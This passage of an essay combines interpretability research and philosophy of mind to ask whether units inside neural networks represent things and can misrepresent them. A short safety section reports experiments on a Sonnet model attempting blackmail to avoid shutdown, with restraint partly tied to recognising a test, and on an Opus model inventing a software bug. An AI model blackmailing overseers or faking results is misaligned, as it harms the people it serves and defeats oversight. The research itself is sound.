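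Whether a model uses a state can also depend on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the list whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named. It also changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence, so it must have used information about the language from some other source for those tasks.

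On a theory that requires use, the "Spanish" state can keep its content even when the model is only continuing a passage. On Millikan's view, a bee's dance keeps its content even if no other bee is watching. Similarly, the "Spanish" state has consumers in the model, even if they don't use it during some tasks. This argument would not apply if no task ever depended on the state.

The study also applies the method to safety, and here some of the claims about content have much more support than others.

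| Claim | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test helps to stop Sonnet 4.5 from attempting blackmail | Delete the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" | Attempts rise from 0 to 13 in 180 runs |
| Training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethics makes its reports more honest by activating related concepts | Delete the directions for those concepts | A dishonesty score that training had reduced from 0.25 to 0.07 goes back up to 0.22 |
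| Opus 4.5 recognises invented search results as an attempt to manipulate it | None | "Fake" and "injection" are high in the list |
| Opus 4.6 has a reaction of panic before it invents a software bug | None | "Panic" is high in the list |

In the blackmail test, the model reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The researchers deleted 28 directions at once, including those for "sham", "mock" and "experiment". The model still declined to attempt blackmail in most runs, but the result shows that its restraint depended partly on some of these directions. The result doesn't show whether the directions stand for "this is a test", "this is fiction" or "something here is false", since any of these would be a good reason not to take the emails at face value. The researchers could distinguish these meanings by repeating the deletion with a test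 that involves no fiction, or with a story that the model has no reason to think is a test.

The "panic" claim needs a more basic experiment first: deleting that direction to see whether Opus 4.6 still invents the bug. If it does, the word might reflect only what people tend to write about programmers who are about to fake a result. If it doesn't, the direction could still represent either the model's own reaction or a description of the situation. Testing whether the direction has the same effect when the model reads about someone else in a panic would help distinguish the two.

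## Can a single neuron or direction carry content at all?

Anyone who asks whether the "panic" direction stands for the model's own reaction or someone else's assumes that a direction can stand for something. Some philosophers deny that parts of the brain can stand for anything, because they think only a whole creature can know, believe or think about something. Most interpretability researchers accept that parts of a model can represent things, but they disagree about whether those parts are neurons, directions or something larger.

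### The mereological fallacy

In a 2003 book, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that neuroscientists make a mistake when they write that the brain knows or decides something. They called it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (Schaal 2005), a review of the book, explains that the fallacy is to apply to the brain psychological concepts that make sense only for a whole animal. Similarly, an aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but the engines themselves don't fly.

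Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, defend this view by looking at how we tell what someone believes. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look for it shows that she thinks it is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't go and look for the cat, or look puzzled when it isn't there. They conclude that it makes no sense to say that her cortex believes anything, so no experiment could show that it does. They allow exceptions for sensations, since a leg can hurt.

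They also deny that the brain contains information the way a book does. We can work out facts about the past from a tree's rings, but nobody encoded those facts in the trunk. On their view, a code exists only where its users have agreed on its conventions, so there can't be a neural code.

Bennett and Hacker think it is also a mistake to say that a computer literally remembers or calculates. This mistake isn't mereological, because the whole computer doesn't do these things either. By their standards, neither the dog unit nor the model it belongs to recognises dogs.

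Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things similar enough to believing and deciding to justify stretching the words. In a passage that Bennett and Hacker quote, he compares a young child, who can "sort of believe that her Daddy is a doctor", with a part of the brain that sort of believes there is an open door ahead. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes Dennett's approach as attributing increasingly simple psychological properties to the brain. The properties have to get simpler, or the explanation would never end. If a model understood dogs only because it had a part that understood dogs, we would still have to explain how the part understood them. But a part that only makes "barked" more likely when the passage is about dogs doesn't need to understand anything.

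Bennett and Hacker reply that it is unclear what follows from having only a sort of belief. They ask whether it gives part of the brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason. This is a fair question about belief, but representation need not be a weak form of belief. A road sign represents a bend without believing there is one, and a single word in a book can stand for dogs although only the reader thinks about them. So the mereological fallacy is a good reason not to say that a unit knows or thinks something, but a weak reason to deny that it represents something.

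The argument about codes is more relevant, but it assumes that representation always depends on agreed conventions. Normative theorists deny this, and the bee dance is a good example for them, since bees never agreed on what it means. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and reports that neuroscientists who know of the criticism don't endorse it.

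### Cells that respond to one person

If parts can represent things, a single cell might represent a single person. According to Hu and colleagues, neuroscientists in the 1960s and 1970s proposed "gnostic" cells and face cells to explain how the brain represents objects. The best-known evidence for cells like these in people came in 2005 from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who studied epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in their brains to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and to her written name, but not to most other pictures. Her face and her written name look nothing alike, so the cell can't have been responding to a simple visual pattern.

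The experiment couldn't show that a cell responded only to one person. In the first session, the researchers showed each patient about 90 pictures. They then chose the ones that had made a cell respond and tested more pictures of the same people or things. Suppose a patient can recognise 20,000 people, places and things, and a cell responds to 100 of them. If the researchers choose 90 pictures of different things at random, the chance that the cell responds to at least one is about 36%, and to exactly one about 29%. So about four out of five such cells that respond at all will seem to respond to only one thing, although each responds to 100. The follow-up pictures won't reveal the other 99, because they show only the thing the cell has already responded to.

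The other triggers may be related. One of the cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Such a cell may still help to recognise Aniston, but it is doubtful that "Jennifer Aniston" is its whole content.

Information can also be spread over many cells, so that no single cell is necessary. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex where researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own. In artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity sometimes predicts its importance poorly, though a 2020 study found individually meaningful units that did affect behaviour. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against smaller and larger units.

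### Three concepts in two dimensions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons are enough for a simple case. Suppose they take these values on passages about three topics:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
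|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Tax | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| Football | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 fires (has a positive value) on both dogs and tax. But each of the three topics has its own direction, 120° from the other two. A later layer can detect dogs by projecting the activations onto the dog direction, (0.87, 0.50). The result is 1 for a passage about dogs and −0.5 for a passage about tax or football, so the layer can distinguish dogs from the other two topics.

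The method fails when topics occur together. If the vectors for two topics add up, a passage about tax on dog breeders gives (0, 1), and its projections onto the dog and tax directions are only 0.5 each. A passage about all three topics gives (0, 0), the same as a passage about none. This matters little if such passages are rare. If each topic occurs independently in 5% of passages, only about one passage in 140 has two or more. Superposition is therefore an efficient way to represent many concepts that seldom occur together.

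On a crude causal theory, neuron 2 means "dogs or tax". But the later layer in this example uses weighted sums of both neurons, not neuron 2 alone, so on a theory that bases content on how consumers use a signal, the direction represents dogs. Neuron 2 is part of the vehicle that carries this content, as the letter "o" is part of the word "dog" without meaning anything about dogs.

### Which directions?

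If directions are the vehicles, researchers need a way to find the right ones. They hoped sparse autoencoders would do this, but the features an autoencoder finds depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, which suggests that the smaller one had missed something. For instance, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. Adding other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there.

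Some features in the larger autoencoders resembled several smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn these six features. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training encourages this because it penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose the blue and square directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1. With separate features, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. So the autoencoder may learn "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The label would accurately describe when the feature fires, but the feature would exist only because of the penalty.

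To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained an autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's 49,152 features. It rebuilt each feature from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time, so the parts were usually informative. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. Even a complete breakdown wouldn't prevent "Einstein" from being a single content, just as "dog" is still one concept even if, as Katz thought, it has components.

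Features can also change when the autoencoder's size stays the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2. The autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The researchers counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of features in the second group, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

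The unstable features fired less often, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but the automatic labels could still score well. Checking stability can therefore reveal a problem that, as Heap and colleagues found, can go unnoticed when a feature has a good label.

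Although the unstable features changed between runs, the space they spanned together changed much less. One possible explanation is that different sets of directions can describe the same space equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

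If only the plane is reproducible, a researcher has little reason to assign content to any single direction in it. A direction that is stable across runs may still not belong to the network. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46°, so two features that count as matching can still be quite different. Because every run used the same training method, all of them could also learn the same unnecessary combination, such as "blue square". If the dog unit is a feature, it should reappear in autoencoders of different sizes as well as from different random starts. We would also need to know whether later layers use it.

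### The strong feature hypothesis

One proposal for making models safe is to list all their features and check whether each is dangerous. This needs much more than a few reliable directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that a network represents some or many of the things it computes with as directions. The strong version is that it represents all or nearly all of them this way. The strong feature hypothesis adds to the strong version that every direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe everything the network computes, which would support the safety proposal.

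Smith doubts there is a natural list of simple concepts for the features to match. We could treat "dog" as simple, or as a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". Using a larger autoencoder doesn't settle this, because with enough features it could have one for every example in its data, which would catalogue the data perfectly without explaining anything.

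He also argues that a unit could have an important role without corresponding to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a procedure may count the repetitions. Someone who knows the program can easily understand the counter, but it is hard to label from the texts on which it is active. This is a problem for labels based on co-occurrence, but not for the idea that units have content, since the counter could still represent the number of repetitions on a contextual or normative theory.

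Smith thinks that a unit's meaning is its use in the network, and that this may vary. In small language models, he found features that seemed to carry information about whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. The texts that activated them most strongly suggested that many had a more specific role. This brings back some of the worries about holism, but it doesn't show that the unit has no content of its own, since a word has a meaning even though it means something only as part of a language.

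Smith's most important objection is that a network can do something without representing how to do it. He takes this point from Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program might store the rule for how a knight moves, but if applying a rule always required another stored rule, the program would never get started. At some point it must simply behave in the right way. A program may also choose a move because a search through thousands of positions ranked it highest, and no single unit need represent that reason. If a model could deceive people in this way, a list of its features might not include deception.

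There is also direct evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction can represent which day it is. In a later review of his post, Smith says he should have been bolder and called the hypothesis wrong. He also reports that the hypothesis has become much less influential, and that researchers now use autoencoders more for exploration than for finding a network's true variables.

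These arguments are convincing against the claim that features are a complete description of a network. They don't count against the weak version, which Smith accepts and which is enough for the dog unit to carry content.

### A few hundred neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they thought each neuron responded to too many unrelated things to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

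They looked for a small circuit, a set of units that together produce this preference. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the preference remained. They then did the reverse, replacing the circuit's activations and leaving the rest alone. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons produced almost the full preference on its own, and replacing its activations removed almost all of the preference. These circuits were as small as the ones they found using autoencoder features.

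According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work had missed this partly because it looked at the output of each feed-forward block instead of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from the outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. This makes sense because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but not to each entry of the output. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap. Neurons are also already part of the network, so they don't change with an autoencoder's size or random seed, and they leave no reconstruction error.

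Another task required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried out steps such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This is good evidence that a small group of neurons can carry content, but weaker evidence that any one of them does. In the example with three topics, a circuit for dogs would need only two neurons, and one of them would also fire on tax.

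Other researchers have looked for neurons that specialise in a relation, such as the one between a product and the company that makes it. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off a relation's neurons made the model worse at recalling facts of that type, and that switching off more of them made it worse still. But some relations shared neurons even when they had little to do with each other, and switching off one relation's neurons could improve the model's performance on another.

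In the ICML workshop paper *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) re-examined this method. They found that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, and that the results depend on which internal signal researchers use to choose the neurons. They also found that the overlap between relations wasn't just a result of the same people or things appearing in both sets of facts.

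Hirlimann and colleagues had trouble finding a strong set of neurons for the relation between products and companies. When they narrowed it to cars and their manufacturers, switching off the neurons they found had a much larger effect. They conclude that the broad category combined several different things. The people who designed the test chose that category, so the model may have had no single unit for it. A failure to find neurons for a concept can therefore result from a poorly chosen label. Similarly, a unit that seems to respond to two concepts may represent a single concept that researchers haven't thought of.

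### Three readings of a mixed unit

Suppose a unit fires on passages about dogs and on passages about hot dogs. It might have two contents, as the word "bank" does. It might have one broader content, such as the word "dog", whatever it refers to. Or it might represent dogs and sometimes fire on hot dogs by mistake. The firings are the same on all three readings, but we can look at what the unit does to the model's next word:

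| Reading | On passages about dogs | On passages about hot dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Two contents | Makes "barked" more likely, which helps | Makes "mustard" more likely, which helps |
| One broader content, the word "dog" | Makes another "dog" more likely, which helps | Makes another "dog" more likely, which helps |
| Dogs, sometimes in error | Makes "barked" more likely, which helps | Makes "barked" more likely, which does harm |

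A researcher can delete the unit to check whether it helps. Neuron 2 in the example with three topics fits the first row. Deleting it reduces the dog projection from 1 to 0.75 on passages about dogs, and the tax projection by the same amount on passages about tax, so it helps with both topics. If we give neuron 2 content of its own, we therefore have to give it two contents, one about dogs and one about tax.

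Combining two contents into one, such as "dog or hot dog", would hide a real difference between the first two rows, even though it is always possible. A single broader content is more plausible when later layers treat both kinds of passage alike. If other units help those layers tell the passages apart, the signal more plausibly has two contents.

The results might be hard to interpret. A unit could make "barked" slightly more likely in passages about hot dogs only because its direction overlaps with others. That would be a side effect of superposition, and it isn't clear that it should count as a mistake about dogs. The unit might also fire on hot dogs because the passage is likely to mention a real dog soon, just as the Aniston cell might respond to Kudrow because she reminds the patient of Aniston. That need not be an error. To choose the third reading, we need both evidence that firing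 on hot dogs harms the model's predictions and a standard by which it is wrong.

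## Can a network's internal state be wrong, and by what standard?

A unit for dogs can fire on hot dogs by mistake only if there is some standard that its firing fails to meet. Researchers need such a standard both to find the unit for a concept and to judge whether its firing is correct. If a network sometimes makes mistakes, its unit for a concept won't match the concept perfectly, so a researcher who looks for a perfect match may reject the right unit.

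### A horse unit that fires on cows

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an AI researcher called John applies the example of the cow at night to a network that removes noise from pictures. Given a noisy picture of a cow in the dark, the network activates its horse state and fills in a horse. John points out that most interpretability methods look for a state that is active if and only if a horse is present. The state that really represents horses fails this test because the cow also activates it. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the state is polysemantic, when it has one content and the network has made a mistake.

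In an invented example, a researcher shows a captioning network 1,000 pictures, including 200 of horses and 40 of cows at night. The network captions 30 of the cows "horse", and its horse unit fires on those 30 and on 190 of the horses. The unit's precision is 0.86 and its recall is 0.95. The researcher also trains a probe, which finds a direction that is active on all 200 horses and nothing else, so its precision and recall are both 1. Such a direction could exist if an early layer encodes the faint outline of a cow's horns but later layers ignore it. But when the network captions a cow "horse", the horse unit is active and the probe's direction isn't, so only the unit can help explain the caption.

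Checking which unit goes wrong when the network does is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that the unit's content is "horse". One commenter on the dialogue thinks that the network has made no mistake, and that the researcher should have considered the label "looks like a horse". But we can redescribe any state in terms of how things look to the network, and then no network is ever wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, because "looks like a horse" is shorthand for "a horse or anything else that activates the unit".

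Another commenter warns that the mistake may come from the method. A sparse-autoencoder feature for cats may fire on raccoons when the network's own cat state does not, because the feature depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained. An imperfect cat detector at one layer also need not make the whole network wrong, because a later layer may correct its errors.

### What training selected the unit for

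John proposes a remedy from teleosemantics, which is to ask what training optimised a unit to do, as well as what it does now. If training optimised the unit to fire on horses, that is its function, and it fails to perform this function when it fires on a cow. John isn't committed to this theory, but offers it to show that the problem may be solvable, though not by looking only at correlations in the finished network.

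The comparison between training and natural selection can be made fairly exact. Training usually changes each weight w by a small step,

> w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is, and η sets the size of the step. The same calculation gives ∂L/∂a, the effect on the loss of slightly increasing a unit's activation a. Suppose this is negative on pictures of horses and positive on pictures of cows at night. Training then pushes the unit to fire on horses and not to fire on cows, even if it never completely succeeds. That is a good reason to call its firing on cows an error, and the reason doesn't depend on which label a researcher prefers.

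However, training acts on the whole network, so how it changes one unit depends on the others. One commenter argues that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units for things like "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them. Suppose one unit fires on horses and cows at night, another fires on horses and submarines, and a third fires only when both of the others do. The third unit fires only on horses. When the first unit fires on a cow, the second and third don't fire, so a small change in the first makes no difference to the loss. Training therefore doesn't push the first unit to ignore cows, and there is little reason to call its firing on them a mistake. A researcher who labelled the first unit "horse" would have mislabelled it, even if the network classified every picture correctly.

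The remedy works less well if the training data contained no cows at night. Another commenter points out that training then never selected against firing on them. A defender can reply, as Millikan does about the hoverfly, that the unit persisted because it fired on horses, and that the missing cows play no part in this explanation. But the unit's firing on animals with a horse's outline explains its persistence equally well, and a cow in the dark may have that outline.

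The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. On this view, firing on the cow was a malfunction if it leads to a correction that stops the unit from doing it again. This fits a person whose friend points out the cow's horns. But it implies that no state of a network can be wrong if its developers never train it again, which seems mistaken. Whether a state is wrong today also shouldn't depend on whether a company decides to retrain the network next year.

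### Predictions that turn out wrong

Another proposal in the same discussion relies on prediction instead of selection. On this view, a horse state is mistaken if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If she expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, she was wrong. But if she thought brown fur and black and white patches were equally likely, her state may simply mean "horse or cow at night". The commenter thinks this fits our ordinary idea of a mistake better than selection does, since we can be wrong about things that didn't affect our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

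We can test this proposal, but many cases fall between confidence and an even chance. Suppose a network can't tell horses from cows in the dark, and 90% of the animals it sees there are horses. We measure its loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If it gives each animal a 90% chance of being a horse, its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it gives each a 50% chance. Its loss on a cow is then 2.30, even though no other probability would give it a lower average loss.

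The network made a bad prediction about this cow by following the best available policy. Its state was wrong if we judge it by this one picture, but not if we judge it by the policy, in which case its content might be "probably a horse", which the cow doesn't make false. The proposal needs a rule for choosing between these judgements. It also assumes we know what counts as a prediction. The prediction is easy to identify in a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, because training compares its output with the actual frame. It is less clear for a single unit whose firing has many small effects, none of which is a prediction on its own.

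Things that don't exist are a useful test of the proposal. A theory that relies on correlation can't explain how a state could be about Santa Claus, because there is no Santa for it to correlate with. But a commenter observes that someone who believes Santa is green and hates fun will make bad predictions about what other people say about him. It is plausible that this belief is wrong because it conflicts with a shared story. But if the same account applied to every state of a language model, the dog unit could be wrong only about what people say about dogs.

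### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a language model can be about dogs at all when every input is text. They call this the vector grounding problem. The connection they are looking for is reference to things in the world, and they argue that a state has it if two conditions hold:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
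2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Dogs affect what people write, which in turn affects the model. This route is indirect, but most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium and can still think about it because of what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to one more link in a chain of testimony.

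They argue that pictures alone wouldn't solve the problem. In their thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network has far richer data than a language model, but it still only predicts recordings that other beings made. A robot's body needn't help either. In SayCan, a real system, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot but learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds. Newer systems train a single model on images, language and movement together, so success in the world can affect which internal states survive. On this account, the second condition is what matters.

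### The case from fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text. In preference tuning, for instance, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. They are supposed to prefer factually accurate answers, among other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which help the model answer accurately survive this training because they carry information about the world. Whether an answer about dogs is accurate depends on dogs, so the standard for judging such a state lies outside the text.

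The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure gave a model intentionality, since earlier training is mostly what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output is a separate matter from meaningful states, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system might have none. This reply seems right, because a short period of selection can change what something is for, and some theories of function count only recent selection.

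It is harder to show that preference tuning selects for truth. Many people believe that dogs see only in black and white, but dogs can distinguish blue from yellow. If the people comparing a model's answers share this belief, they will reward the false answer. Training then favours states that track what these people believe, whether or not it is true. A defender of the view that preference tuning selects for truth can reply that people's opinions are useful guides because most of them are true, just as a heron's shadow is useful to a fish because herons cast such shadows. Training in which a program checks the answer, such as by testing whether code runs, is a stronger example because the model's success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

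If content depends on history, two identical networks can differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained only on text prediction that, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as one that has also had preference tuning. On their view, some states could have content in the second model that they lack in the first, even though a researcher who compared every neuron, direction and intervention would find no difference. They also hold that a "Swamp LLM", whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained model, has no content until it acquires a history of its own, much as Shea holds for Swampman. Anyone who accepts this has to treat the training record as evidence about content, since the finished network can't provide all the evidence.

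Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference to the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary raises the example of a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. As with an AI model, engineers tune the controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour, and people judge what counts as success. Another reader adds that no amount of causal complexity amounts to understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that their models understand anything. The controller is a better objection. A teleosemanticist could accept that its states represent temperature in a very simple way, but that reply will satisfy only people who already think that such a simple device can have states with content.

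### Dogs, or talk about dogs?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction can sometimes be enough without preference tuning. Their best cases are board games such as Othello, where tracking the board explains why a network's predictions succeed. They also mention tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. If someone gives it a few colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code of another colour, whether its answer is right depends on that colour.

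A board game is an easier case than a dog, though, because the rules and the earlier moves determine the position. Computers also generate many of the games that researchers use for training, so there may never have been a physical board. A list of moves therefore gives a model everything there is to know about the game, whereas a passage about a dog leaves out most facts about the dog and may be fiction.

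A model that only predicts text does well when it repeats what people write, even when that is false, as in Williams's example of Poland's capital. A state that tracked the truth about dogs' eyes would sometimes make the model's predictions worse, so training seems to select for states that track what people say about dogs.

But sometimes the best way to predict what people will write is to track what they are writing about. Suppose an honest report begins with a dog that won't put its paw down and ends with a vet pulling out a thorn. The thorn caused both the limp and the report's last sentence. A model whose states carry information about the likely cause of the limp can predict the ending better than one whose states only carry information about which words often follow "paw". Training could favour the first kind of state because it tracks something about the dog. In a short story, both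 sentences come from the author's plan rather than a real thorn, but the same states are equally useful for prediction.

This makes it hard to assign the dog unit a single content. If its content is "the passage is about a dog", the unit is correct on both the report and the story. "There is a dog" would make it wrong about the story, even though firing there helps the model just as much. The first content is therefore better for a model trained only on text prediction. There would be a stronger case that a state is about dogs themselves if it fired only when the model treated a passage as factual and helped the model work out what really happened. Preference tuning for accuracy could strengthen that case further.

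### Externalism and the stop sign

According to externalism, what a state means depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history or surroundings. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this idea to machines. In their opening example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage after an imaginary network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but they don't explain this. With different training data, the same starting network could have ended up identifying people's politics or favourite films.

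SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that it expresses contents like "high risk" because of this causal history. They adapt Kripke's idea that a name refers to a person because a causal chain connects our use of the name to the occasion when someone first gave it to that person. The name can still refer to the person even if much of what we believe about them is false. But Cappelen and Dever think existing versions of externalism depend too much on human features, such as a speaker's intention to use a name as others do, so they try to describe the causal connection in more abstract terms that a machine could satisfy.

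SmartCredit can therefore be wrong in a way that its training doesn't measure. Suppose the old assessors always gave low scores to people from one neighbourhood, even though those people repaid their loans. A network that copies the assessors perfectly has no training error. But if its scores inherit their content from the assessors' scores, they are about creditworthiness, and the scores for that neighbourhood are wrong. The inheritance is less certain for a unit in the middle of the network, because no assessor ever produced a number for it to copy. When Lucie asks what one neuron's value of 13,483 means, the bank answers that it means nothing by itself.

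Cappelen and Dever also ask what makes a network a stop-sign detector, and discuss adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that fool a network but not a person. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a network classify it as a speed-limit sign. If the network's content depended only on what it responds to, that content would be "stop sign without those stickers", and the network would have made no mistake.

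An externalist can say instead that the network learned from pictures that people had labelled as stop signs, and that a stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign. This explains why the network was wrong, however many altered signs fool it. But the training pictures were also examples of red octagons, and of stop signs in good condition, so the externalist has to explain what determines which kind matters. One answer is that the people who labelled the pictures had stop signs in mind. That is a good answer for the network's output, but a weaker one for an internal unit, because nobody knew the unit would exist.

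Cappelen and Dever propose choosing between theories of content for machines by asking which would give interpreters the most knowledge. This test favours the content "stop sign", since a driver learns more from a detector of stop signs than from a detector of whatever triggers it. But like the interpretive views, it makes a machine's content depend partly on the interpreter's needs.

The same difficulty arises for a unit that works like a concept, as Beckmann and Queloz say the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. People can apply a concept correctly or incorrectly, but the feature's activation comes in degrees. If it fires weakly on another bridge, this may be a small mistake, or a correct sign that the bridge is similar. We can't tell which from the strength of the firing, so we would have to find out whether later layers use a weak signal as a tentative identification or as a comparison.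 If they use it as a comparison, the weak firing is correct even though the bridge isn't the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Four standards for one cow

The standards are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a network receives video from a camera in a field, predicts the next frame, and writes a caption. It learned to write captions from people who saw only the video and usually wrote "horse" when a cow passed in the dark. The designers kept a separate record of which animals were really there. Now a cow walks past at night, and the network's horse unit fires.

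| Standard | What we compare the firing with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' labels | Their record of the animals in the field | Wrong |
| Training objective for captions | What people wrote about similar video | Right |
| Network's own predictions | What the next frames show when a light comes on | Wrong if it confidently predicted a horse |
| Community's usage | What English speakers call the animal after a good look | Wrong |

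The designers' labels and ordinary usage agree here, but they could differ. If the designers had decided to record donkeys as horses to save time, the unit's response to a donkey would be correct by their labels but wrong by ordinary usage. The training objective disagrees with the designers' labels because the people who wrote the captions were also fooled. If the designers had used their own record as the training data, the cow would be an error by the training objective too.

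The network can be right in one prediction and wrong in another. It correctly predicts that people would write the caption "horse", but its predicted frame is wrong when the light reveals the cow's horns. If the horse unit contributes to both predictions, training on captions rewards the unit for firing on the cow, while training on frames penalises it. The unit's function then depends on how much weight training gave to each task.

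The designers' record and the community's usage are good standards for a caption, because people will read it as English. It is less clear why either should apply to a unit inside the network, unless training has given that standard some influence there. The training objective and the network's predictions seem more suitable, since they concern how the unit came about and what it does. By those standards, a horse unit that responds to a cow can be correct even though the word "horse" would be wrong. A researcher who reports that the unit "made a mistake" should therefore say which standard it failed, because another researcher using a different standard could correctly report that it didn't.

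### Contents with no English name

All four standards were applied to a unit labelled with an English word, but the unit's content may not match any English word, or anything else that people can currently say. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call such contents alien. They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds that the crucial factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, or something that doesn't fit our ideas of disease or weather at all.

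Even if a system writes fluent English, its sentence "Lucie is high risk" could mean something different from what we would mean by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously. Models learn from human text, but training selects for success at prediction or at earning reward, and the categories most useful for that may not be ours.

If the dog unit had such a content, its 50 firings on other passages might all be correct. "Dog" would be the nearest English word, and researchers would mistake the difference between the unit's concept and ours for errors by the network. They couldn't fix this by switching to a more accurate word, as they might have with "household pet", because English would have none.

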